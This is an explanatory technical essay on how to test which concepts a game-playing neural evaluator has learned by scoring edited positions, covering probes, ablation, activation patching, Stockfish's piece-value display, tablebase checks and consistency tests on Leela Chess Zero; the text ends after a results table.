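# What a neural network's evaluation of an edited position shows about the concepts it has learned

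## Evaluators, concepts and the four explanations of a result

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves with the help of a function that gives each position a number estimating which side is better and by how much. In the strongest programs this function is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights fitted by training to millions of positions. Because nobody wrote the network's rules, researchers can't look up whether it contains a concept such as the idea that two bishops together are worth more than a bishop and a knight. They often test for a concept by changing one thing on the board and comparing the network's scores for the two positions. If the scores differ, they infer that the network has the concept, and if not, that it lacks it.

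Comparing a network's scores for the original and edited positions takes little effort and requires no access to the network's internals. But the comparison supports much weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from it, because a score can change, or stay the same, for several unrelated reasons.

### What an evaluator returns, and what search does with it

An *evaluator* is a network that takes a position and returns a score. Some evaluators give an expected result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Others give an advantage in pawns, where +1.0 is roughly as good as an extra pawn.

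AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi purely by playing against itself, has an evaluator of the former sort. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its chess network in detail. The board goes in as an 8×8×119 block of numbers that records where every piece stands, now and over the previous seven half-moves, along with castling rights and a few counters. Twenty successive blocks of layers transform this input, and the numbers they produce on the way are the network's *activations*. Two output stages then read the last block. The *value head* returns v, the expected result of the game, and the *policy head* returns **p**, a probability for each possible next move:

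(**p**, v) = f(position)

Training pulls v towards the results of AlphaZero's own games and **p** towards the moves that its search preferred.

*Search* is the program's examination of possible future moves. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends lines of play step by step. The policy head guides the search towards moves worth examining, the value head scores the positions reached, and the search uses those scores to update its estimates of the moves that led there. During self-play, AlphaZero ran 800 of these passes, called simulations, for each move. Stockfish, the highest-rated chess engine on the list used in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), instead combines a network that scores each position with an alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Until August 2023, its code also included a "classical" evaluation that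 experts had built by hand from chess concepts, according to the Stockfish wiki text in Lichess' *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. Anyone could read that code to see which concepts it used. The network that replaced it is about 250 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, but its concepts cannot be identified by reading it in the same way.

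Search can correct an evaluator's mistakes and so hide them. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which two players fill the cells of a board and each tries to join one pair of opposite edges. They built boards that a player can win only by correctly using a particular Hex pattern. During training, the agent's pass rate rose earlier with search than with its policy head alone. Someone who tested only the complete program at that stage would have credited the network with patterns that the search was finding.

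The reverse happens too. Stockfish 8 searches deeper during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function, as McGrath and colleagues point out, does not have to account for a queen that the opponent is about to capture. Its raw score can then be far off even though the program plays well. Any score should therefore be labeled as coming from the network alone or from the network plus search. V denotes the score from the network alone.

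### Concepts as functions of the board

A *concept*, for the purpose of these tests, is a function of the board, a rule that assigns a number to every position. The bishop pair is an easy one:

c(x) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Some concepts have a value that everyone can agree on in a given position, but mobility is harder to define. Chess players use the word for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. A programmer also has to decide whether to count squares that enemy pawns guard, and how much an extra knight move is worth compared with an extra queen move. McGrath and colleagues took their mobility function from the code of Stockfish 8. Another engine's function would have defined a slightly different concept, and a network might track one closely and the other only loosely, so a claim about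 "mobility" is about the particular function the researcher used.

Writing the function down also reveals accidental matches. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, the task is to find a short Python function that returns True on positions where a side has kept its advantage and False on positions where it has lost it. The function "Black has a pawn on d6" did this correctly for one set of examples, but it returned True on a nearby position where the advantage was gone, because the pawn had only coincided with whatever mattered in the first set.

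### Three claims inside "the network has the concept"

People who write that a network "has" a concept may mean that it *encodes* the concept, *uses* it, or applies it correctly in every position. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A network encodes a concept when one can recover the concept's value from the network's activations. This claim is informative only if a simple function can recover the value, and can do so better from the activations than from the input. Without these conditions, every function of the board would count as encoded in the raw board, since it can in principle be computed from it, and no layer can add information that the input lacked. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted picture, which holds exactly as much information as the original but is much harder to look at.

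A network uses a concept when the activations that encode it help cause the output under discussion. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work in the field largely assumed that networks use the information they encode. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) examined a network that judges how one sentence bears on another. Nearly every location studied encoded the relation between matching noun phrases, but that information affected the answer in only a few of them.

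Correct application is also a separate matter. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, but the reach still misses. Information alone gives no grounds for calling anything a mistake, so Harding's 2023 criteria for representation, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

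*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that networks often learn many patterns that are each reliable in a limited range of cases, without learning a single general rule. A concept that works in ordinary positions may therefore fail in rarer ones. For example, superhuman Go networks can misjudge groups of stones that encircle another group.

The Hex agent shows how hard it can be to tell which claim has failed. A *dead cell* in Hex is an empty cell that cannot affect the outcome, whichever colour fills it, so playing there wastes a move. At the end of training, the agent still played in dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. It may have encoded dead cells poorly, and the internal readings for them were weaker than for other patterns. Or the result may already have been settled, so that a wasted move made no difference and training did not discourage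 it. Lovering and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but did not run the experiment that would decide between the two.

### The comparison in symbols

Call the original position x and the edited one x′. An *edit* is a deliberate and known change to the input position. The *evaluation change* is

Δ = V(x′) − V(x),

with both scores taken from White's side, since a score for the side to move would flip its sign whenever the edit changed whose turn it is. By itself Δ has no right or wrong value. It needs a partner, the change that correct play would justify:

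Δ* = V*(x′) − V*(x),

where V* is the true value of a position.

In chess, V* can't be computed for most positions. It is also coarse, because under perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss. Taking away White's bishop pair in a drawn position will very often leave a drawn position, so Δ* is exactly zero. Researchers usually want a finer standard, such as the expected result between strong players, and they usually approximate it with a deep search by a strong engine. V* is easier to obtain in Hex, where perfect-play solutions exist for small boards. Dead cells also give an exact Δ* on a board of any size. Adding a stone of either colour to a dead cell, without changing whose turn it is, gives a Δ* of zero by definition, so any change the evaluator reports is error.

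Stockfish's "eval" command has made a version of this comparison since June 2021. It takes a piece off the board, evaluates the position, puts the piece back, and prints the resulting estimate of the piece's value, according to the change note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*. Removing a white bishop deprives White of material, mobility, control of some diagonals and possibly the bishop pair all at once, so Δ measures the effect of the whole edit, not just the change in the concept under test. Careful experimenters therefore add a *control edit*, which is of the same size and kind but leaves that concept unchanged.

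### Three ways to look inside

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. The usual form is linear,

ĉ = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations at one layer and the fitting procedure sets w and b from positions with known values of c. The test is whether ĉ matches c on positions the probe has not met. It needs a baseline, because a probe can succeed through its own flexibility. Lovering and colleagues scrambled the cells of each Hex board in a fixed way, which keeps the information and destroys its meaning in Hex, and counted only the accuracy that a probe achieved beyond its accuracy on the scrambled boards. High accuracy is evidence that the network encodes the concept. It is not evidence of use, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also warn against the opposite inference, since low accuracy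 may mean only that the probe was too simple.

*Ablation* removes part of the network's internal activity to find out what the output depends on. One can set some activations to zero, replace them with their average over many positions, or subtract just the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If the score changes, it depended on something in the removed part, but it is less certain that this was the concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports from earlier work that such removals can leave some of the target information behind or damage other properties that go along with it.

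*Activation patching* replaces activations instead of deleting them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which one runs the network on x′, stores the activations at a chosen place, then runs it on x while overwriting that place with the stored values, and checks whether the score moves from V(x) towards V(x′). The technique needs two inputs that differ in one respect, and an edit experiment already has them. Researchers often report the patch's effect as a fraction of Δ, but that fraction is meaningless when Δ is close to zero. If the edit leaves the score unchanged, the effect therefore has to be measured another way, such as with a probe at a later layer or by patching into another position where the concept does change the score.

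Probes and interventions work best together. Freeborn recounts an experiment by Li and colleagues on a network that had learned the disc-flipping game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving a picture of the board. A probe recovered the state of individual squares with an error rate as low as about 2%, which is evidence that the network encodes the board. The experimenters then altered the activations until the probe gave a different board, and the network's predicted moves shifted to ones that were legal on the altered board. This shift is evidence that the network uses the encoded board to predict moves.

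### Four explanations of one result

Suppose White has two bishops in position x, and the edit replaces the light-squared bishop with a knight. By the best available standard, this should weaken White's position, but Δ is close to zero. There are four possible explanations.

**Absent concept.** Nothing in the network distinguishes positions with the bishop pair from otherwise similar positions without it.

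**Encoded but overridden.** The network computes the concept, but something else outweighs it before the output. AlphaZero's value head, for example, ends in the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to +1. If the bishop pair adds 0.2 to the number going in and everything else adds up to 0.3, the pair raises the score from 0.29 to 0.46. If White is far ahead and everything else adds up to 2.5, the same 0.2 raises the score from 0.987 to 0.991, an effect nearly forty times smaller. The smaller effect may be correct, because a player who is a queen up wins with or without the bishop pair. An override can also come from a component that pushes against particular outputs. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a single component in Maia-3, a small chess network, that suppresses aimless knight moves.

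**Redundant encoding.** Two or more features or pathways carry the same information, so removing one changes little. For example, one feature might count White's bishops, another might respond when White's long-range pieces cover diagonals of both colours, and later layers might add a bonus if either is active. If the edit switches off the bishop count, the second feature could stay active because White's queen stands on a light-squared diagonal, and the network would still add the bonus. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, whose output stays the same when one of two active inputs is removed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes redundancy as very common in neural networks and warns that experiments that remove one cause at a time will systematically miss it. Redundancy can also make ablation and patching appear to contradict each other. In the idealised model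 of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), patching in a single carrier of the information flips the network's decision, although deleting any single carrier has no effect.

**Distribution shift.** The edited position differs from those the network trained on, so its score may be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, if White still had both knights before the bishop-for-knight swap, White now has three, which hardly ever happens in a real game.

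Legal and sensible positions can be unfamiliar too. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo, which is grandmaster strength. Its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. Probes trained on standard positions lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on Chess960 positions, depending on the concept and the type of probe. The probes themselves may have caused part of that loss, because the activations were unfamiliar to them too. But the Othello network's predictions followed the altered board even when no legal game could have produced it, so a position's unfamiliarity is a reason to doubt a result but not enough to reject it.

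The table gives what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Evaluation change Δ | Probe | Second edit | Internal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent concept | About the same as for a control edit | No better than its baseline at any layer | Other edits to the concept do no more than their controls | No concept-specific activity to remove or transfer |
| Encoded but overridden | Small, whatever Δ* is | Correct on both x and x′ | The same edit moves the score in a position without the outweighing factor | Ablating the outweighing part lets the concept's effect through |
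| Redundant encoding | Small if the edit disturbs only one route | Good on ordinary positions; on x′ it depends which route the probe reads | An edit that disturbs both routes moves the score, though neither edit alone did | Removing one carrier does little, removing all of them does a lot; patching in one may be enough |
| Distribution shift | Anything, including the wrong sign | Good on ordinary positions, worse on x′ | An equally odd control edit disturbs the score as much; a more natural concept edit gives a sensible Δ | Orderly effects in ordinary positions, erratic ones in x′ |

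A Δ near zero fits every row. It also fits a case between absence and override, where the network encodes the concept but does not use it to compute the score. Someone with only the scores cannot distinguish this case from an absent concept, however many edits they try.

A nonzero Δ is hardly more decisive. For example, two invented evaluators both score in pawns. Evaluator A values a bishop at 3.3 and a knight at 3.0, and has no term for the bishop pair. Evaluator B values both pieces at 3.0 and adds 0.3 for owning both bishops. Replacing one of White's two bishops with a knight gives Δ = −0.3 in both, so this number cannot show that only B has the concept, however precisely it is measured. A second edit can distinguish them. If White has only one bishop and it is replaced with a knight, A's score drops by 0.3 again and B's does not change. Real networks do not simply add such terms, so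 the difference between the two changes is an estimate that needs many positions to support it. If the first swap leaves White with three knights, an unknown part of the −0.3 may also arise because the position is unlike those the network was trained on.

Evidence from inside the network narrows the choice of explanation but does not always settle it. Suppose Δ is near zero and a probe correctly detects the pair in x and its loss in x′. That rules out an absent concept. It does not separate override from redundancy, because the probe may be tracking the bishop count while the score follows the diagonals. Repeating the edit in a level position, with the queen off the light squares, changes both conditions at once, so finding out which one mattered takes two further edits. Sometimes even those are not enough. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that if removing information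 about either of two properties has the same effect on behaviour, the experiment cannot show which property was responsible. The bishop pair and control of diagonals on both colours rise and fall together in most games, and only positions where one is present without the other can show which the score depends on.

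## Choosing the edit and stating in advance what it should do

Any edit to a board changes dozens of properties at once, so someone who looks at Δ first will nearly always find an explanation for it afterwards. Experimenters can guard against this by writing down the claim, choosing the edit, checking the position it produces, finding out how much the true value changes, and predicting the evaluator's output, all before looking at Δ.

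### Writing a claim that can fail

Research on Atari agents, networks that learn old video games from the screen image, has often explained what an agent learned without testing the explanation. Much of it relied on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. A common way to make one is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this for every patch, so each map is a large batch of edit experiments. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, started from 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those three the evidence was more saliency maps, from extra runs of the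 game.

Some of the claims could not have been proved wrong. One was that an agent noticed a diver on the screen but mistook it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show it had not. Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims instead follow a fixed pattern, naming the set of objects that is salient, the representation the agent is therefore said to have learned, and the behaviour that results from that representation.

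The paper's main example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good player digs a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. Trained agents do this too, and their saliency maps often highlight the area around the tunnel, so people concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Put into the pattern, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there. Stated this way, the claim implies that the agent should treat a tunnel in much the same way wherever it is in the wall.

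Atrey and colleagues tested this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the state of the game. They slid the whole wall sideways, which keeps the tunnel intact. Saliency around the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. In other trials, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, or reflected the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle. The original saliency pattern did not persist. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location, and that the popular claim does not hold for all tunnels.

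The first of these conclusions is better supported than the second. The experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it is evidence about aiming only if saliency changes when behaviour does. Another experiment in the same study gives a reason to doubt that it does. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's figure. The experimenters fixed the score display, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by differing amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The Breakout test is therefore good evidence against inferring a tunnel strategy from a saliency map. To find out whether the agent aims at tunnels, one would also have to move the tunnel and record where the ball goes.

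For a board-game evaluator, a claim of this kind needs a verb for what the network does with the concept, a function that defines the concept, and a range of positions where the claim applies. An example is "In level middlegames, this evaluator uses the bishop pair, as defined by c(x), to raise its score for the side that has it." A set of edits can contradict this claim, whereas "The network understands the bishop pair" lacks all three parts. The verb has to be "uses" because a change in the score is evidence about what the output depends on.

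### Three classes of edit

Atrey and colleagues sort edits by whether they alter the pixels, the underlying state of the game, or the concepts a person would use to describe it.

A *distortion* changes only pixels. Blurring part of a Breakout screen leaves the ball, bricks and paddle where they were, but it produces an image that the game could never display, and there is no particular reason to expect the network's output on that image to be meaningful. A similar problem arises in board games. AlphaZero's input includes the positions after the previous seven half-moves, so an experimenter who replaces a bishop with a knight on only the current board creates an input in which the piece changed without anyone making a move.

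A *semantics-preserving* edit changes the state of the game but keeps the concept of interest. For example, rotating a Go board, or reflecting a chess position from left to right once neither side can castle, moves the pieces but doesn't change the position's true value. Any nonzero Δ is therefore an error, as it is when a stone is added to a dead cell in Hex.

A *fat-hand* edit changes other relevant things besides the one the experimenter meant to change. The term comes from the causal modelling literature. Atrey and colleagues give the example of teleporting the player's figure, which also changes its distance from every enemy. Removing a chess piece is always a fat-hand edit.

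A concept test needs an edit that changes the concept and little else, which this list does not include. Atrey and colleagues did not need one, because they were testing whether saliency survived changes that should not have mattered. Chess allows only approximations to such an edit, and the closer ones tend to produce stranger positions. Suppose White has bishops on e2 and e3, which are squares of different colours. Replacing one with a knight removes the bishop pair but also changes how White's pieces move. Moving the e3 bishop to d3 removes the pair and leaves the material unchanged. But White now has two bishops on light squares, which can happen in a real game only if a pawn has promoted to a bishop, so very few such positions will have appeared in a network's training. The second edit isolates the concept better, but it is a worse test of how the network evaluates familiar positions.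 It is better to use both edits, because they have different side effects.

### Edits that make the task easier

If an agent does worse after an edit, the edited game may just be harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests Atari agents mainly on simplified games, where a competent player should do at least as well as before. The paper's collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games, made by overwriting the game's memory while it runs.

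Pong shows why such edits can be informative. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so an agent can return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In one variation, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but the paddle's height is no longer a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work on Pong had found that agents did rely on the opponent's position, even though their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents attended to everything that mattered.

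Other variations stop the traffic in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player in Kangaroo. A Space Invaders variation moves the protective shields sideways by one or three pixels, a change people often fail to notice.

Blüml and colleagues used human players to check whether their edits made the games easier. They recruited about 130 people, had each practise one of 15 games, and measured their scores on the original and then on a variation. People did better on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the edit added police cars that chase the player but also raised the rewards, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

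Across about 30 variations of 17 games, the performance of every type of agent fell, usually by a lot. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, still averaged above the human benchmark on the edited games, but its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games from the human study. Changes of colour barely affected agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. One type, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, though most gameplay changes still caused large drops for agents of this kind.

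Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. Their design rules out difficulty as the explanation for lower scores in most of the games, but it does not rule out distribution shift, because a game that is easier for a person may still be unfamiliar to a network. For example, the Pong agent's training never included a paddle standing still while the ball flew away from it. In that case, the edit at least disables a specific shortcut. When nobody can identify the shortcut that an edit disables, unfamiliarity explains a lower score just as well as reliance on a shortcut does.

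### Checking the edited position: Stockfish's piece values

An edit can easily produce a position that the network should not be scoring, as Stockfish's "eval" command shows. The command removes each piece in turn and prints an estimate of its value. The change note for the 2021 version, on Next Chess Move, includes a full example. Black is to move and is a pawn ahead, but the network scores the position at +1.54 for White. The older hand-built evaluation, which Stockfish still had at the time, scores it at −1.00, in Black's favor.

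The Stockfish source code calculates each piece's value as the score before removal minus the score after it, both from White's side. This value has the opposite sign to Δ, so a Black piece that helps Black gets a negative printed value, and removing it gives a positive Δ. The table lists five of the 23 removals.

| Black piece removed | Printed value | Δ | What else the removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
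| Pawn on e5 | +0.12 | −0.12 | Opens the diagonal of Black's g7 bishop |
| Pawn on h4 | +1.17 | −1.17 | Leaves White's king in check with Black to move |
| Bishop on e8 | −1.62 | +1.62 | Leaves Black's king in check with Black to move |
| Bishop on g7 | −3.32 | +3.32 | Removes a defender from beside Black's king |
| Knight on d6 | −4.82 | +4.82 | Leaves the e8 bishop undefended |

Taken at face value, this Δ means that the e5 pawn is worth almost nothing to Black, and is even a very slight burden. That is plausible, because the pawn blocks Black's own bishop on g7, which could otherwise reach all the way to a1. Removing the pawn loses material but opens the diagonal, and these two effects might roughly cancel out. The Δ is therefore very little help in determining whether the network "knows that pawns are valuable".

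Removing the h4 pawn creates an illegal position. The pawn is the only piece between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, so without it White's king is in check on Black's turn. White would have had to deal with that check on the previous move. The printed +1.17 suggests that the pawn is a much greater burden and that removing it helps Black by more than a pawn, but it does not measure the pawn's effect, because the edited position has no true value and Δ* therefore does not exist.

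The e8 bishop stands between White's queen on d8 and Black's king on g8, so removing it puts Black in check. The resulting position is legal, but Stockfish does not use its static evaluation, the score without any search, when the side to move is in check. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the code, the main evaluation function begins by asserting that the side to move is not in check, and the "eval" command prints no evaluation for a position that is already in check. However, the loop that calculates piece values skips only the kings, and it calls the network directly after each removal without testing for check or legality. The −1.62 is thus the network's output for a kind of position that the program never uses the network to score during play. The check, rather than a difference between good and bad bishops, may explain why this is about half the value printed for the other Black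 bishop.

Although the d6 knight's value comes from a legal position without a check, it plausibly includes some of the danger to the e8 bishop, which White's queen attacks and only the knight defends. The printed value is 4.82, against 3.71 for White's own knight. Networks of this type are weakest when pieces are under attack, because the search handles captures. Renegade is another chess engine with a small evaluation network, and its developers state that the network works best in positions with no winning captures.

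There is a further complication inside Stockfish's network. Its final layers come in eight versions, or *buckets*, and the number of pieces on the board decides which one produces the score. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the rule for this design:

bucket = (number of pieces − 1) div 4,

where "div" means division without a remainder. The example has 25 pieces, which gives bucket 6. Every removal leaves 24, which gives bucket 5. So each of the 23 printed values compares the outputs of two different subnetworks. The command also prints what every bucket would return for the unedited position. Bucket 6 gives +1.54 for White and bucket 5 gives +1.60, so changing the bucket alone moves the score by 0.06. That hardly matters for a rook, but it is half the size of the value printed for the e5 pawn. Nor is there any guarantee that the difference would still be 0.06 after the pawn has gone. Bucket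 7, which handles 29 to 32 pieces, scores the same board at −1.37, a clear advantage for Black, probably because it never trained on positions with so few pieces.

This problem is easy to avoid. A position with 26, 27 or 28 pieces stays in bucket 6 when one piece is removed, and replacing a piece instead of deleting it never changes the bucket.

If we used Stockfish's final evaluation instead of the network's own output, removing a queen could change the arithmetic and the choice of network as well as the position. In the 2026 code, the program multiplies the network's output by a factor that depends on how much material remains, shrinks it as moves go by without a capture or a pawn move, and switches to a smaller network when one side is far ahead in material. The piece-value display avoids this by always calling the large network. Its 2021 numbers are out of date, though, because the network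 has changed a good deal since then. For instance, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758* (2026) mentions a part of the network devoted to "Threats", whereas the 2021 note lists threats only as a term of the hand-built evaluation.

People who score edited positions with a search have the same problem with legality. Siderite, in *The REAL value of chess pieces*, describes a browser tool that removes each piece and has Stockfish search 20 half-moves ahead. In one puzzle, the tool gave a White bishop a value that Siderite calls nonsensical, because the position without the bishop was invalid. The negative value it gave a Black pawn in the same puzzle was sound, because White was winning by about ten pawns' worth with the pawn on the board, but Black could have drawn without it.

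In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato removes many combinations of pieces and averages their effects, a method known as Shapley values. When a removal produces an illegal position, the program gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it records a draw. This lets the calculation continue, but switching the side to move is a second edit, and the recorded draw is a placeholder rather than an evaluation. In an experiment on a single concept, it is better to discard such positions and report how many there were.

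### Finding out how much the true value changes

Once the edited position passes these checks, the next step is to estimate Δ*. For small endgames, an experimenter can find it exactly by looking up x and x′ in an *endgame tablebase*, a database of the results of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The two results show whether the edit turned a win into a draw.

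In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it changed the result under perfect play. In 4,733,080 positions with a king and a pawn on each side, a strong network's policy head alone made 20,884 mistakes. With a search of 400 simulations, the program made 423.

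One of their examples works as a ready-made edit. White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion against a king and a rook. Moving White's king to d3 wins, while moving it to c3 only draws. The two resulting positions differ only in that king's square. The value was 0.91 for the drawn position and 0.85 for the won one, so going from c3 to d3 gives a Δ of −0.06, whereas Δ* is +1. Without the tablebase, someone might have concluded from the small Δ that the king's exact square did not matter there.

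The same example shows that search can be an unreliable standard. The search still selected the drawing move after 6,000 simulations and settled on a winning one only at about 12,000. The largest budget in the main experiments was 1,600 simulations. An experimenter who approximated V* with a search of that size would have wrongly concluded that the evaluator was right.

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, and the deep search that researchers use instead is not fully independent of the network. A search uses an evaluator to score the positions at the end of its lines, and if that evaluator makes the same mistake in all of them, searching deeper may not remove it. Training can also link the network to search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from the evaluations that moderate-depth searches gave to millions of positions. It is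 therefore useful to check the estimate of Δ* with a second engine whose network was trained differently, and to increase the search budget until the estimate stops changing.

The original and edited positions should also get the same amount of search. Spinnato allowed Stockfish five seconds for each original position and a tenth of a second for each edited one. The shorter limit is reasonable when a board has up to 10,000 edited versions, but it may account for part of any difference in evaluation between the original and an edited version.

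### Predicting the direction and the size

The experimenter has to specify which output the edit should change. For a claim about the value head, that output is the score, but for a claim about why the program chose a move, it is that move's standing relative to the others. Removing White's queen from a chess position greatly changes the score, but the queen may have nothing to do with White's best move.

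*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a method for claims about moves. In its main example, White moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a White knight on a4 protects the bishop. Older methods highlighted White's queen, which takes no part in the tactic, because removing it changes the score so much. They also highlighted a Black pawn on c6, because removing it makes a different bishop move attractive.

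SARFA starts from Q(x, a), the expected result of playing move a in position x. It converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1, and the share of the chosen move â is

P(x, â) = exp Q(x, â) / Σₐ exp Q(x, a).

The first quantity, Δp = P(x, â) − P(x′, â), is how much the chosen move's share falls after the edit. If the edit lowers Q by the same amount for every move, the numerator and denominator of P shrink by the same factor and Δp is exactly zero, which is how SARFA discounts the queen.

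The second quantity deals with the pawn. SARFA leaves out the chosen move, calculates the shares of the remaining moves before and after the edit, and measures how far they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D) and combines the two quantities into a score for the edited piece:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. In an invented example with three moves, the chosen move has Q = 2 before the edit and the others have 1 and 0.

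| Edit | Q after the edit | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move loses 9 | −7, −8, −9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move loses 3 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Only the worst move gains 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The uniform loss disappears completely. The improvement in another move is only partly discounted, because a better alternative reduces the chosen move's share without changing the chosen move's Q. The results also depend on the units, since the exponentials give very different values for an advantage of 2 pawns and the same advantage written as 200 hundredths of a pawn.

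Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. Forty players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, and 41% and 25% with the maps from two older methods. SARFA also came closer than the older methods to strong players' opinions about which pieces mattered in 100 puzzles. Both results show that SARFA's maps are useful to chess players, but they are weaker evidence about the program's own calculation, which need not depend on the pieces that people consider important.

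When the claim is about the score, SARFA's discount removes the effect being tested. The bishop pair improves White's prospects after almost any move that keeps both bishops, so taking it away lowers most values of Q by similar amounts. S will therefore be close to zero even if the evaluator uses the bishop pair in every position.

The predicted size depends on the units too. Spinnato converts Stockfish's scores into White's chance of winning with a formula in which a rise from 0 to +1 pawn adds about 9 percentage points and a rise from +5 to +6 adds about 4. So if the evaluator returns an expected result, a predicted change of "about half a pawn" has to be converted, and its converted size depends on the starting score. The prediction should also state how small a change would count as no change, based on how much control edits move the score.

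The e5 pawn in the Stockfish example illustrates a complete prediction. The claim is that the evaluator gives this pawn almost no value because it blocks the bishop on g7. The test is to remove the bishop, treat the result as the new original position, and then remove the pawn. Neither removal leaves a king in check, and the boards with 24 and 23 pieces both use bucket 5. With no bishop to block, the pawn should be worth about as much as Black's other pawns, which range from 0.84 to 1.81 if we exclude the h4 pawn, whose value came from an illegal position. The prediction is therefore that Δ will rise from −0.12 to between +0.8 and +1.8. If Δ stays below +0.3, the claim has failed, and a value between +0.3 and +0.8 is inconclusive. Before the test, a deep search should evaluate the positions with and without the pawn, both before and after the bishop's removal, because losing the bishop may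 also change the pawn's true value.

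## When the evaluation changes: the concept, or any edit at all

Suppose Δ rises to +1.2 in the e5-pawn test, which is within the predicted range. This supports the claim about the blocked bishop only if the evaluator's scores rarely move that far when the true value stays the same, so it is worth measuring how far they move in that case.

### How far scores move when they should not

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero with four kinds of edit that should leave the expected result unchanged, or nearly so. The program scored each position with a search of 400 nodes, where a node is one position that the network evaluates, and returned a number from −1 to +1. The four rules were:

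- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the move that the program considers best should hardly change its score.
- **Board transformation.** Without pawns or castling rights, a chessboard has no fixed direction, so rotating or reflecting it changes nothing.
- **Colour mirroring.** Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White, along with the turn to move, produces the same game with the colours exchanged.

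Fluri and colleagues tested board transformations on artificial positions, in which each side had the same four pieces on random squares. They tested the other three rules on middlegame positions from master games. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the two scores differed by more than each threshold.

| Edit | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
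| Board transformation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

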